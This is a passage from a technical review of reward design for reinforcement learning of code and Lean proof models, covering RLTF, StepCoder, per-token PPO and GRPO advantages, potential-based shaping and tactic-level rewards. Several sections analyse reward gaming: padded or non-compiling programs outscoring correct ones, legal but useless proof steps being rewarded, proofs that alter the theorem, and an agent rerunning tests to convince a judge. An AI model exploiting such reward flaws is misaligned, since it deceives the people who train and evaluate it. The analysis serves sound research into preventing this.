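*RLTF* (Reinforcement Learning from Unit Test Feedback), by Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), is much closer to the C++ version of RLSF and appeared almost a year before it. It combines the four-level reward with a penalty on the line named in a Python error message and a reward for the share of tests passed, so it already had both main ingredients of RLSF's C++ rule. Jha and colleagues cite neither RLTF nor CodeRL.

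RLTF uses the locations of errors, since its paper gives formulas for the first and last token of the penalised line. *Process-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2025) also describes it this way, but *Execution-Grounded Credit Assignment for GRPO in Code Generation* (2026) describes RLTF as a method that does not locate errors.

Liu and colleagues first sort errors by how well the message locates them. An undefined name, a division by zero or an operation on the wrong type leads to a penalty on the reported line. A program that runs out of time or calls itself too many times has a fault in its overall logic, so the penalty covers all of it. RLTF ignores faulty indentation and unclosed triple quotes when it assigns this penalty, because such errors have too many possible causes. This sorting sensibly guards against blaming the wrong line, but the categories are specific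 to Python, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that another language would need new ones.

RLTF starts with a penalty of −0.3 for each token on the line with the error, then multiplies it by the length of the program divided by the length of the line. In a 40-token program, each token on a 22-token line with an error gets about −0.55, while each token on a 6-token line gets −2. The total is −12 in both cases, so an error on a short line counts as much as one on a long line.

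For failed tests, RLTF gives the whole program a reward of −0.3 + 1.3 × the share of tests passed. A program that passes 60% of its tests gets 0.48. As in RLSF, this reward gives partial credit but does not locate the error.

Liu and colleagues measured the effect by adding one part of the reward at a time, using CodeT5 on the 5,000 test problems of APPS. The last column shows how often at least one of 1,000 attempts passed:

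| Training | One attempt | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised learning only | 1.30% | 17.80% |
| Four-level reward added | 1.37% | 18.31% |
| Line penalty added | 1.41% | 19.32% |
| Share of tests added | 1.45% | 19.92% |

With one attempt, the line penalty added 0.04 percentage points, or two problems out of 5,000, which could easily be chance. With 1,000 attempts, it added about one percentage point, or 50 problems, more than either of the other rewards. When Liu and colleagues varied the penalty from −0.1 to −0.5, Pass@1 stayed between 1.36% and 1.40%, compared with 1.31% when they set it to zero. The line penalty probably helped a little, but these results don't isolate the effect of location, because a program with an error received an additional penalty as well as a better-placed one.

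RLSF's main addition to this line of work is therefore its range. Jha and colleagues applied one procedure to compilers, an algebra system and a chemistry toolkit, whereas RLTF covered only Python programs.

### Updating only the code that ran

*StepCoder* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) is a cleaner test of placement because it keeps the reward the same and changes only which tokens it affects. A test can't check code it never runs. For one APPS problem, a test input runs only 75% of the reference solution, because the rest is in branches that the input doesn't reach. StepCoder therefore leaves unexecuted tokens out of the update and uses the four-level reward for the others.

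This approach also works for failed tests, where the compiler reports no error. It excludes code that can't have caused the failure, but it doesn't identify the mistake among the lines that did run. In the overflow example, all three lines run on every test, so StepCoder would treat them alike.

StepCoder also has a curriculum. The model first completes a reference solution that is nearly finished, then has to write more and more of it as its success rate improves. Dou and colleagues tested the two parts separately and together on APPS+, a cleaned version of APPS. They used the same 6.7-billion-parameter model, DeepSeek-Coder-Instruct, for every method:

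| Method | Pass@1 on APPS+ |
|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 31.7% |
| PPOCoder | 32.1% |
| RLTF | 32.7% |
| PPO with unexecuted tokens left out | 34.6% |
| PPO with the curriculum | 35.5% |
| StepCoder, with both | 36.1% |

Leaving out unexecuted tokens added 2.9 percentage points to plain PPO's score, but only 0.6 when the curriculum was already in place. RLTF, which penalizes specific lines and rewards the share of tests passed, scored one point higher than plain PPO. But on HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems not used in training, RLTF scored 76.8% and plain PPO 78.0%.

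These gains from better placement are far smaller than the 16-point gap between RLSF and its yes-or-no baseline. The tasks and models differ, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they make it more likely that much of RLSF's improvement in C++ came from adding the test results.

### Newer ways of placing the reward

Several methods from 2026 address weaknesses of the line-by-line approach. *BoT-GRPO* (2026) trains models to write components for React, a toolkit for building web pages. It gives each line with a compiler error a penalty of −1, and smaller penalties to lines up to three away. This helps when the compiler reports an error a few lines after the actual mistake, but it also penalises more correct code. It wouldn't help with a missing brace that the compiler reports at the end of a long file.

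*BoT-GRPO* can also divide the compiler's penalty by the number of flagged lines. This would help with the forgotten declaration of `total`, where one omission produces errors on two other lines. Without the division, the total penalty for a single mistake grows with the number of times the program uses the variable. In addition to formal checks, the method uses a language model as a judge to pick out up to three harmful lines, which receive smaller penalties of 0.1 to 0.3 each.

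Failed tests are harder to use because they come without a line number. *Execution-Grounded Credit Assignment* runs the model's program and a reference solution on the first test that fails, and looks for the earliest point where their variables differ. It concentrates the GRPO advantage there and leaves later tokens out of the update. For program C, which starts its loop at 1 instead of 0, the difference would appear as soon as the loop begins. The method needs a reference solution with a similar structure and another language model to match the two runs.

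Even a perfect comparison of the runs can point to the wrong line. In the overflow example, the mistake is the type on line 1, but `total` is 0 after that line in both the faulty program and a correct one. The values first differ inside the loop on line 2, when the sum becomes too large for that type.

RLSF's C++ experiment does not separate the effect of the information in the reward from the effect of its placement, but some other methods change only one of the two. *RLPF* (2026) gives failed programs a graded reward for the whole output, depending on whether they failed to compile, crashed or printed a wrong answer. The grade adds information but does not locate the error. *BoostAPR* (2026), which trains models to repair programs, divides one score for the whole repair among the edited lines. If the score is 1 and two lines have weights of 0.8 and 0.2, each token in a 4-token first line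 gets 0.2 and each token in a 10-token second line gets 0.02. The total stays at 1 however the weights change.

*BoostAPR* learns its weights from data, so they have no formal guarantee. A researcher could instead set them from a compiler's error report and compare that run with one that divides the same score evenly. Both runs would have the same test results and total reward, so any difference in Pass@1 would come from where the reward was placed.

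## What per-token rewards do to the training update

RLSF gives each token its own reward, but PPO doesn't adjust a token's probability according to that number alone. An early choice can cause a later error, so PPO considers everything the output earns from that token onwards. This total is called the *return*:

Rₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

Here rₜ is the reward at token t. The discount γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. Language-model training usually sets it to 1, so the return is a plain sum.

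In the summing program with `totl` on its second line, the three lines had 12, 22 and 6 tokens, with rewards of 1, 0 and 1 per token. The return is 18 at the first token, 6 at every token of the faulty line, and 1 at the program's last token, which is correct. The faulty tokens have a higher return than this correct token only because more of the program was still to come. PPO therefore compares each return with its value function's estimate of the usual return from that point.

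### How PPO spreads a reward over earlier tokens

Let Vₜ be the value estimate just before token t. Once the model has written the token, PPO can calculate how much better or worse things went than expected:

δₜ = rₜ + γVₜ₊₁ − Vₜ

*Generalised advantage estimation*, or GAE, combines these differences. It starts at the last token, whose advantage is just its own δ, and works backwards. Kim and Yun give the rule as

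Aₜ = δₜ + γλAₜ₊₁

where λ (lambda) is a setting between 0 and 1 that controls how far a surprise travels back.

For example, suppose an output has five tokens and a checker marks only the third as wrong. The value function expects 0.9 for each remaining token, so its estimate is 4.5 at the start and 0 at the end. With γ = 1, the advantages are:

| Token | Reward | Advantage, λ = 0 | Advantage, λ = 0.5 | Advantage, λ = 1 |
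|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.10 | −0.06 | −0.50 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.10 | −0.31 | −0.60 |
| 3 | 0 | −0.90 | −0.83 | −0.70 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

When λ is 0, only the third token gets a negative advantage. When λ is 1, the first two tokens get advantages nearly as negative, although the checker accepted both. PPO users commonly choose a λ of about 0.95, so a reward vector that pinpoints an error loses much of that precision before it reaches the policy. Jha and colleagues don't report the γ or λ they used, so it's hard to tell how local RLSF's feedback was in practice.

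A token's return includes the rewards of later tokens, so a reported error also lowers the returns of the tokens before it. This can help when the checker reports an error in the wrong place. In the earlier example of the forgotten declaration, only the faulty first line receives a reward of 1 per token, but its tokens still have a low return because the two lines after it receive no reward. PPO can therefore make the faulty line less likely even though the compiler reported no error there.

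With an outcome reward, every r before the last token is 0, so δ at those tokens is the change in the value estimate. The value function has to learn where outputs go wrong from the final reward alone. A reward vector provides some of that information directly.

### Adding a number to one token's advantage

GRPO has no value function, and some variants add the checker's reward for a token directly to that token's advantage. In the earlier group of four programs, GRPO gave −0.58 to every token of program B. If a variant adds a penalty of −0.5 to the misspelled name, that token gets −1.08 and the others stay at −0.58. This is equivalent to calculating the return of the extra reward with γ = 0, so extra rewards on later tokens don't affect a token's advantage.

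The method is simple and applies feedback at the location the checker reports, so it depends more heavily on that location being correct. In the forgotten declaration example, the extra penalties would go to the two correct lines, and line 1 would get only the −0.58 it shares with the rest of the program.

Kim and Yun use this approach for Lean proofs, adding each tactic's score to the tactic's first token. They also tried returns, which did slightly worse. With 64 attempts per problem, the model trained with returns solved 57.5% of MiniF2F, a set of formal competition problems, compared with 59.2% for direct addition. On a second benchmark, ProofNet, it solved 18.6% compared with 19.0%, a difference within the variation between evaluations. They found training with returns unstable, and explain that returns need a value function or similar estimator to control their scale and noise. Their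 result is a reason to avoid returns in GRPO, but it doesn't show that PPO would do better without them.

### When a broken program earns more than a correct one

Because PPO adds up the rewards, a per-token reward can change which output is best. RLSF's C++ rule gives 0 to tokens on lines with compiler errors and 1 + r to all others, where r is the share of tests passed. Suppose every line has ten tokens:

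- A 20-line program with one bad line doesn't compile, so r is 0. Its 19 good lines earn 19 × 10 × 1 = 190.
- A correct 9-line program passes every test, so r is 1. It earns 9 × 10 × 2 = 180.

The broken program earns the higher total. The tokens marking the start and end of an output add 2 each to the correct program and nothing to the broken one, but that only brings the correct program to 184. The rule also rewards padding, since adding ten tokens of harmless code to the finished correct program would earn another 20. The value function doesn't remove this incentive, because subtracting a baseline lowers the return for every choice at a given point by the same amount.

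The problem arises only when the model can choose the length of its output and nothing offsets the extra reward for a longer one. Dividing each program's total reward by its number of tokens would give the broken program 0.95 and the correct one 2. Discounting with γ = 0.99 also helps, giving the correct program about 119 and the broken one less than 87, wherever its bad line is. Many PPO implementations rescale the advantages across a batch, but this doesn't change which program has the larger return.

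The problem hardly matters for the task that Jha and colleagues chose, because the prompt largely determines the program's length. Each prompt contains a line of pseudo-code for every line of C++, and the programs average 14.7 lines. If two programs both have T tokens, one that doesn't compile gets a reward below T and one that compiles gets at least T, so the rule ranks them correctly. The problem would be more of a concern in open-ended programming, where the prompt constrains length less.

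The chemistry rule has a smaller margin because a correct answer earns only one extra point, at the end token. A correct molecule of 10 tokens earns 11 points, while a wrong one of 13 tokens with a single flagged atom earns 12. The prompt limits the length here too, but less strictly than line-by-line pseudo-code does.

*Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) gives a general condition under which maximising step rewards also maximises the final outcome. The step rewards must never rank a worse action above the best one, and even a tie between them can lead to a worse final outcome. In the earlier Game of 24 puzzle, the arithmetic check gives the same reward to 13 − 9 = 4, which can lead to 24, and 13 + 9 = 22, which can't.

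### Extra rewards that leave the best output unchanged

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describe a kind of extra reward that avoids this problem. The designer chooses a function Φ (phi), called the *potential*, which assigns a number to each situation. For a language model, the situation is the prompt plus the text so far. A step from situation s to situation s′ then earns an extra

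γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

on top of its original reward. This is called *potential-based shaping*.

Suppose an output has three tokens and γ = 1, so the model goes from situation s₀ through s₁ and s₂ to s₃. The extra rewards are Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁) and Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₂). Their sum is *telescoping*: Φ(s₁) and Φ(s₂) each appear once with a plus and once with a minus, so they cancel and leave Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀). If the designer sets the potential of every finished output to 0, the sum is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the prompt.

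Shaping therefore changes the total reward of every output for a given prompt by the same amount, so the best output stays the best. Similarly, partway through an output, all continuations from situation s lose the same Φ(s), so the best next token stays the same. A discount γ below 1 doesn't affect this conclusion, because the cancelling terms carry the same power of γ.

A flat bonus of 1 for each correct token equals the increase in a potential that counts the correct tokens so far, but proper shaping would also return that potential to 0 at the end. The broken 20-line program finishes with a count of 190, which proper shaping would subtract at the last step. Without this subtraction, outputs with more correct tokens have larger totals.

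A useful choice of Φ is the model's chance of passing the check from the current point. In the Lean proof of "p or q", suppose the model has a 50% chance of success before it writes a tactic. If it writes `left`, the remaining goal is p, which it can't prove, so the chance falls to 0. Shaping gives `left` a reward of −0.5 and gives 0 to `exact h`, the line where Lean reports the error. The penalty therefore falls on the actual mistake, but the training program would have to estimate the probabilities, for instance by having the model attempt the rest of the proof many times from each point.

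Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that maximising a step's advantage under any policy leads to the same best policy as maximising the original reward. The advantage is how much the step improves on what that policy would usually achieve. For text, the result follows from the telescoping argument, because the advantage equals the original reward plus the change in expected return. Errors in the estimated advantages can still lead training to a worse policy, and the bound on how much worse grows with the number of steps.

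Rewarding each step with the expected return, rather than the change in it, can produce a worse policy. Suppose the reward for each step is the probability of success after it. A solution that stays at a probability of 0.5 for ten steps and then fails collects at least 5, while one that succeeds in three steps collects at most 3. Jia and colleagues construct a problem where this kind of reward leads to a policy that scores at least 1/3 below the best one, with total scores ranging from 0 to 1. They point out that language model training widely uses such rewards.

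The guarantee for shaping assumes that the algorithm uses returns. If a GRPO variant instead adds the shaping reward directly to one token's advantage, the later terms that should cancel it go to other tokens. A token that raises the potential Φ by 0.3 then keeps its bonus even if Φ always falls by 0.3 at the next token. This does no harm if Φ is the policy's exact chance of success, because the change in Φ is then the token's true advantage, but an inaccurate Φ can favour the wrong token. Kim and Yun interpret their Lean rewards as approximate shaping and claim no guarantee. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Generic Correlation to Input-Specific Credit in On-Policy Self Distillation*, also recover a form of shaping from a model that has read pass-or-fail feedback.

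In PPO, shaping with a potential Φ has the same effect on the temporal-difference error δ as adding Φ to the value estimate. A good potential can therefore help early in training, when the value function is still poor, but it adds little once the value function predicts returns well.

### Whether step-level rewards help at all

Shaping is safe but may not be necessary. Jia and colleagues study offline learning, where the learner has a fixed collection of outputs. They ask how much more data the learner needs if it sees only the total reward of each output instead of the reward for each step. Their method fits a reward for every step so that the sums match the observed totals, then trains on the fitted rewards. They prove that this increases the data needed by at most a polynomial factor in the number of steps.

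The fitted rewards could in principle be badly wrong and still have the right sums, if the reward for one step is too high and the reward for another is too low. But when many outputs pass through the same situation and then diverge, the errors can't cancel in all of them. The proof relies on this, and on the data covering the choices that the new policy will make.

The result is less useful for language models because of coverage. Suppose a task has 20 steps with two options each, and the data contains random choices. A policy that always picks the first option makes each choice twice as often as the data does, but its whole sequence is 2²⁰ (about a million) times as likely. The bound uses the smaller, per-step ratio. In text, however, each situation includes everything written so far, so different openings never lead to the same situation. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that the two ratios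 then become essentially the same. The comparison between outcome and step rewards still holds, but the bounds for both can be too large to be informative about real training.

Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, calculate that when only total rewards are available, the number of outputs needed grows as the fourth power of the number of steps, so a task twice as long needs 16 times as many. With step rewards, the number grows as the third power. No algorithm can avoid the extra factor that comes from using only totals.

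Their second result is more relevant to formal verifiers. If an output succeeds only when every step succeeds, the number of outputs an offline learner needs may double with each additional step. Compilation works this way, since one bad line makes a program fail. In the 20-step task, if only one option is right at each step, random choices succeed about once in a million attempts, and the failures provide almost no information. With a verdict on each step, a few attempts would reveal the right options.

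This is a worst case, and a pretrained model is much better than random. If it writes each line correctly 95% of the time, a 20-line program compiles about 36% of the time, which is more than enough for an outcome reward to work.

*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) studies models that learn from their own new outputs, as in PPO and GRPO. When good coverage is possible, outcome rewards again increase the number of samples needed by only about one factor of the output length. But the paper also gives a two-step task where outcome rewards require exponentially many samples in the number of parameters that describe the reward, so an outcome reward may not be enough even when outputs are short.

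All three papers assume that the step rewards define the goal, so that the total or final outcome is a known function of them. RLSF's rewards don't, because a program's total under the C++ rule doesn't measure whether the program works. The theorems compare two ways of observing the same goal, whereas switching from a yes-or-no reward to RLSF also changes the goal. The theorems also count only the amount of data, not the cost of labeling it. Jia and colleagues were partly concerned with the high cost of having people label each step, but a compiler provides line numbers at no extra cost, so even a modest benefit could be worth having.

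The theory does suggest that locating errors should help most when complete successes are rare. Jha and colleagues measured how often programs compiled for three models, and their results fit this:

| Model | Supervised fine-tuning | Yes-or-no reward | RLSF |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder, 1.3 billion parameters | 2.2% | 20.0% | 38.9% |
| CodeGemma, 2 billion | 11.3% | 54.9% | 64.0% |
| Stable Code, 2.7 billion | 12.0% | 48.4% | 54.3% |

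Comparing the two rewards on compilation is fairer than comparing them on passing tests, because the yes-or-no reward depended only on compilation. RLSF's lead was 19 percentage points for DeepSeek-Coder, which started with the fewest successes and so had the most room to improve, and 9 and 6 points for the other two models. Three models are too few to establish a pattern. RLSF's total reward also rises with the number of correct lines, so a single graded reward for the whole program might have produced some of the same gains.

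## Rewarding the steps of a Lean proof

Lean checks each tactic in a proof as well as the whole proof, so a failed attempt can still provide evidence that the model's first ten steps were legal and its eleventh was not. A C++ compiler gives less feedback, because it has no errors to report once a program compiles.

### How Lean checks a proof

Lean treats a mathematical statement as a type, like the types for whole numbers and text in a programming language. A proof is an expression of that type, called a proof term, so Lean checks a proof by checking its type. Few people write proof terms by hand. As *ProofBridge* (2025) explains, most people write tactics instead, and Lean builds the term in the background.

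This theorem is about a function f with f(x) = 2x + 5:

```
theorem shift (f : ℝ → ℝ) (h : f = fun x => 2 * x + 5) :
    ∀ x, f x - 3 = 2 * x + 2 := by
  intro x
  rw [h]
  ring
```

The first tactic takes an arbitrary number x, the second replaces f with its definition, and `ring` settles the remaining equation by algebra. The goal changes as follows:

| Tactic | Goal afterwards |
|---|---|
| `intro x` | f(x) − 3 = 2x + 2 |
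| `rw [h]` | (2x + 5) − 3 = 2x + 2 |
| `ring` | none |

Lean keeps a record of this work. *Leanabell-Prover-V2* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2025) includes one for a similar theorem. It lists the goal before and after each tactic, and the positions in the text where the tactic starts and ends. A training program can use these positions to find the tactic's tokens.

When no goals remain, the kernel checks the finished proof term. Tactics are programs, some of them complicated, and a bug in one could produce a faulty term. The kernel is much smaller and doesn't rely on tactics. Lean accepts or rejects individual tactics earlier, during elaboration.

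### From tactics to advantages

Kim and Yun turn Lean's record into rewards for GRPO. Their training program sorts the tactics of each attempt by where they start in the text and looks for the first error. It then scores every tactic:

- In a proof that Lean accepts, every tactic gets 1.
- In a failed proof, each tactic before the first error gets −0.05.
- The tactic with the first error gets −0.10, and so does every tactic after it.

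Kim and Yun call the last rule *first-error propagation*. Lean can often continue past an error, for example by assuming an intermediate claim whose proof failed, and it may accept later tactics. The rule still counts those tactics as failures, because a model that writes from left to right can't go back and repair the earlier step.

The program then subtracts the group's success rate from each score and adds the result to the advantage of the tactic's first token. That token usually begins the tactic's name, such as `intro` or `ring`, and largely determines what the step does. Its advantage is

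A = (g − mean(g)) / std(g) + (s − mean(g))

where g is 1 if Lean accepts the attempt and 0 if not, and s is the tactic's score. The tactic's other tokens get only the first part, which is the usual GRPO advantage.

Suppose one of four attempts at a theorem succeeds, as in the earlier group of four programs. The success rate is 0.25, and the advantages are:

| Tactic | Outcome term | Process term | Total for the first token |
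|---|---|---|---|
| In the accepted proof | +1.73 | +0.75 | +2.48 |
| In a failed proof, before the first error | −0.58 | −0.30 | −0.88 |
| In a failed proof, from the first error on | −0.58 | −0.35 | −0.93 |

Training therefore pushes correct steps in a failed proof down almost as hard as incorrect ones, because most of the penalty comes from the failure of the whole proof. On an easier theorem, where three of the four attempts succeed, correct steps in the failed proof get −2.53 and incorrect ones get −2.58, so the difference matters even less. The rule also gives useful and redundant steps in an accepted proof the same reward, +2.48. This could encourage padding, but Kim and Yun found that average proof length stayed stable.

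The heavy penalty on legal steps is sometimes justified. In the earlier proof of "p or q", the real mistake was the legal tactic `left`. If another attempt starts with `right` and succeeds, `right` gets +2.48 and `left` gets −0.88. Lean accepts `left`, so its verdict on that step can't reveal the mistake, but comparing outcomes within the group can.

When all four attempts fail, outcome-only GRPO gives the model nothing to learn from. In Kim and Yun's method, the outcome term and the success rate are then both 0, which leaves scores of −0.05 for tactics that Lean accepts and −0.10 for the rest. Equal penalties cancel out on average, so only the difference of 0.05 matters, and it trains the model to prefer tactics that Lean accepts. Every tactic after the first error gets −0.10 regardless of its content, so those tokens add noise to the update but no consistent direction.

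This signal is weak, because first tokens in the mixed group above have advantages at least about ten times as large. It also favours legal steps over useful ones. Kim and Yun give the example of a 2019 International Mathematical Olympiad problem about functions on the integers that satisfy f(2a) + 2f(b) = f(f(a + b)). Their trained model substituted nine pairs of small numbers for a and b, simplified the results and called `omega`, a tactic for linear integer arithmetic that can't reason about an unknown function. Only `omega` got the larger penalty, although the nine substitutions hadn't brought the proof any closer.

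### Results on two benchmarks

Kim and Yun trained two seven-billion-parameter models, STP-Lean and DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, which write Lean code without any reasoning in ordinary language. They first fine-tuned DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 on 500,000 extra examples because its proofs were too poor for reinforcement learning. The main training used 10,000 samples from a collection of 3.26 million proofs, with four attempts per prompt and at most 15 seconds for Lean to check each attempt. It took less than a day on four graphics cards.

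The MiniF2F test set has 244 problems, and ProofNet's has 186, drawn from undergraduate textbooks. A problem counts as solved if at least one attempt passes. The figures after ± are standard deviations.

| Model and training | MiniF2F, 32 attempts | MiniF2F, 64 attempts | ProofNet, 32 attempts | ProofNet, 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STP-Lean before training | 55.9 ± 0.2% | 56.7 ± 0.2% | 17.2 ± 0% | 19.1 ± 0.4% |
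| Outcome reward only | 55.7 ± 1.0% | 57.9 ± 0.5% | 17.4 ± 0.6% | 19.0 ± 0.3% |
| Outcome and tactic rewards | 57.1 ± 0.8% | 59.2 ± 0.5% | 18.6 ± 0.3% | 19.0 ± 0.3% |
| DeepSeek-Prover before training | 54.9 ± 0.7% | 57.2 ± 0.2% | 16.8 ± 0.3% | 17.7 ± 0% |
| Outcome reward only | 55.3 ± 0.4% | 57.4 ± 0.4% | 16.8 ± 0.8% | 17.6 ± 0.8% |
| Outcome and tactic rewards | 56.3 ± 0.6% | 57.8 ± 0.4% | 17.6 ± 0.8% | 18.5 ± 0.3% |

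The clearest gain is STP-Lean's on MiniF2F. With 64 attempts, tactic rewards raised its score 1.3 percentage points above outcome-only training, or about three problems. With the same number of attempts, neither kind of training helped STP-Lean on ProofNet, and DeepSeek-Prover gained 0.4 points on MiniF2F, which is no more than the spread.

Tactic rewards did at least as well as outcome rewards alone in all eight comparisons, so a small benefit is likely. But the comparisons aren't independent, because the results for 32 and 64 attempts come from the same trained models. The spread also seems to come from repeated evaluations of one final model, so a second training run might differ by more than the spread suggests.

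Kim and Yun also trained STP-Lean with the process term alone. With 64 attempts, it solved 56.8% of MiniF2F and 17.9% of ProofNet, no better than the untrained model. They attribute this to the lack of a global objective. The tactic scores still reflect the outcome, since every tactic in an accepted proof gets 1, but in this version only the first token of each tactic receives credit for it.

### Does the location of the error matter?

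Kim and Yun then changed one part of the method at a time. These are STP-Lean's results with 64 attempts:

| Version | MiniF2F | ProofNet |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 59.2 ± 0.5% | 19.0 ± 0.3% |
| No first-error propagation | 58.2 ± 0.7% | 18.3 ± 0.3% |
| Success rate not subtracted | 57.4 ± 0.7% | 18.3 ± 0.5% |
| −0.10 for every tactic in a failed proof | 58.7 ± 0.8% | 18.1 ± 0.6% |
| −0.50 instead of −0.10 from the first error on | 59.2 ± 0.5% | 18.6 ± 0.8% |
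| Process term on every token of the tactic | 57.8 ± 0.7% | 18.1 ± 0.8% |
| Process term on the last token only | 57.5 ± 0.6% | 17.7 ± 0.5% |

The version with equal penalties is the most informative because its reward does not depend on where the error is. Every tactic in a failed proof gets −0.10, so the method only gives the outcome extra weight at the start of each tactic. It still reached 58.7% on MiniF2F, compared with 57.9% for ordinary outcome rewards. With 32 attempts it scored 57.7%, above the full method's 57.1%. Much of the gain on MiniF2F may therefore come from emphasising the tokens that name a tactic rather than from Lean's error reports.

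Two other results point in different directions on whether the location of the error explains most of the improvement. Raising the larger penalty to −0.50 makes the gap between accepted and failed tactics nine times as wide, yet the MiniF2F score stayed at 59.2%. If location explained most of the improvement, strengthening that signal should probably have changed the score. On ProofNet, the full method beat equal penalties by about one point with both 32 and 64 attempts, but that is roughly two problems, so the question remains open.

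The choice of token made a larger difference. Applying the process term to every token of a tactic, or only to its last, removed the whole gain over outcome rewards on MiniF2F. Kim and Yun argue that this is because the first token commits the model to a strategy. By the last token of `nlinarith [...]`, the model has already chosen that tactic. Adding the reward to the 10% of tokens in each tactic where the model was least certain, as well as to the first token, lowered the MiniF2F score to 57.1%.

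Subtracting the success rate stops the method from reinforcing tactics on theorems that the model already proves every time. If all four attempts succeed, each tactic's process term is 1 − 1 = 0. Without the subtraction, each tactic's first token would get +1.

### Time limits are part of the reward

A proof checker needs a time limit during training, and Kim and Yun tested limits of 5, 10, 15 and 30 seconds. Five seconds gave the worst results, because even fairly simple proofs often took longer to check and too few attempts earned a useful reward. Fifteen seconds gave the best overall balance. The 10- and 15-second limits sometimes beat 30 seconds. Kim and Yun attribute this to a bias towards short proofs, which helps because their models write without explanatory reasoning and longer outputs in this style contain more errors.

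The time limit affects which proofs count as correct. A valid proof that takes 20 seconds to check fails under the 15-second limit and passes under the 30-second one, though it could pass under the 15-second limit on a faster computer. The method also penalises an attempt that times out slightly less than one that fails within the limit, because a timed-out attempt gets 0 for its outcome and for every tactic, while a legal tactic in an ordinary failed proof gets −0.05.

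### Grading proofs that already pass

Lean's record contains more than errors, and Ji and Liu's team used it to grade successful proofs. They tried three additions to a success-or-failure reward. One depended on the number of tactics. Another gave more credit for powerful tactics such as `ring`, which can replace many manual steps. The third measured how far a tactic reduced the number of open goals:

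max(0, 1 − goals after / goals before)

This measure rewards finishing a proof but gives no credit for setting it up. In the theorem about f(x) = 2x + 5, `intro x` and `rw [h]` would get 0 because one goal remains after each, and `ring` would get 1. A tactic that splits "p and q" into two goals would also get 0, although splitting is the natural way to start.

Ji and colleagues tested the additions on a 7-billion-parameter model, with 32 attempts per MiniF2F problem. Success-or-failure rewards alone raised its score from 63.1% to 68.4%. Adding the tactic count gave 69.2%, adding the credit for powerful tactics gave 68.0%, and adding the measure of open goals gave 67.2%. These scores differ from 68.4% by only one to three problems, and Ji and colleagues concluded that the simple reward was sufficient.

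Their result doesn't contradict Kim and Yun's, because the two experiments rewarded different things. Ji and colleagues gave each output a single reward, and added the extra scores to it only if Lean had accepted the proof. Failed proofs all got the same reward, however many legal steps they contained.

### Step scores as a fallback

Neither team compared Lean's verdicts with a learned process reward model, a neural network that scores steps. Kim and Yun explained that such models need large sets of labelled steps, which didn't exist for Lean. Ji, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Expected Value Alignment for Generative Reward Modeling in Formal Mathematics Verification*, have since trained a model, Leibniz, on a small set of about 1,800 records. Experts had scored each proposed step for logic, clarity and fit to the current Lean goal. In principle, a model like this could give low scores to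 the nine legal but useless substitutions in the olympiad problem. Its developers describe the scores as a way to choose which steps to check first, not as a replacement for proof checking.

Experiments on mathematics in ordinary language suggest using such scores only where outcomes provide no signal. In *VeriGate*, Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) first measured how common those cases are. Before training, a model with 1.5 billion parameters got no reward on 45.6% of the prompts in MATH, a set of competition problems, and on 82.9% of a harder set. One pass of GRPO training lowered these shares only to 39.9% and 78.2%.

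VeriGate uses ordinary GRPO whenever a group contains both right and wrong answers. If every answer is wrong, a learned process reward model scores the steps instead. The method adds each step's score to those of all later steps, then subtracts the group's mean and divides by its standard deviation. Here are some results for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, where AMC is a set of American competition problems:

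| Training | MATH-500 | AMC |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 39.8% | 15.1% |
| VeriGate | 41.6% | 27.7% |
| VeriGate's step scores on every prompt | 34.0% | 7.2% |
| One combined step score per answer, no checker | 14.2% | 3.6% |

The learned scores helped as a fallback but did harm when they replaced the checker. In a separate test on hard prompts by Agrawal and colleagues, the combined step score rose quickly while the share of correct answers barely changed. The benefit was smaller for a seven-billion-parameter model, which went from 61.7% to 62.3% on MATH-500 and from 42.2% to 45.8% on AMC.

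VeriGate's approach would be easy to try with Lean's verdicts. Kim and Yun add their process term to every group and never divide it by a standard deviation, which is why it stays so small when all attempts fail. If half the tactics in such a group score −0.05 and half −0.10, applying VeriGate's normalisation directly to those scores would turn them into +1 and −1. Lean's verdicts would then influence training about as much as an ordinary outcome reward, but so would the preference for harmless steps that make no progress.

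Summing later rewards made Kim and Yun's training unstable, but it helped VeriGate, which scored only 38.4% on MATH-500 without the sums. VeriGate's normalisation may explain the difference, because it controls the scale of the sums.

In *Lean4AgenticRL*, Wang, Friedland and colleagues (2026) use a similar gate to train agents for software work. They describe an agent's plan in Lean as a series of stages, each with conditions that must hold when it ends. Lean or Python code checks the conditions that a program can decide, and a language model judges the others. In a failed attempt, steps in a completed stage get −0.8 and steps in an incomplete one get −1.2. In a successful attempt, the rewards are 1.5 and 0.5, so any step in a successful attempt gets a higher reward than any step in a failed one.

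These stage rewards apply only when none of the attempts in a group succeed or at least 75% do. Otherwise the reward depends only on the outcome. Wang and colleagues also penalise certain actions, such as repeating the same command, because an agent could rerun a test several times just to convince the judge that it had tried to fix a problem. These checks can only lower a reward, so an agent can't earn extra reward by passing them.

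### Rewards in current provers

The leading Lean provers of 2025 and 2026 mostly don't score individual tactics. ByteDance's *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025) receives a reward of +1 if Lean verifies the finished proof and −1 otherwise. With this reward, its success rate on the training problems rose from about 50% to nearly 90%. The full system solved 88% of PutnamBench, a set of 660 problems from an American undergraduate competition. Meituan's *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026), an open model with 560 billion parameters, also learns from the outcome, with added checks against proofs that alter the theorem. It solved 97.1% of MiniF2F with 72 attempts per problem.

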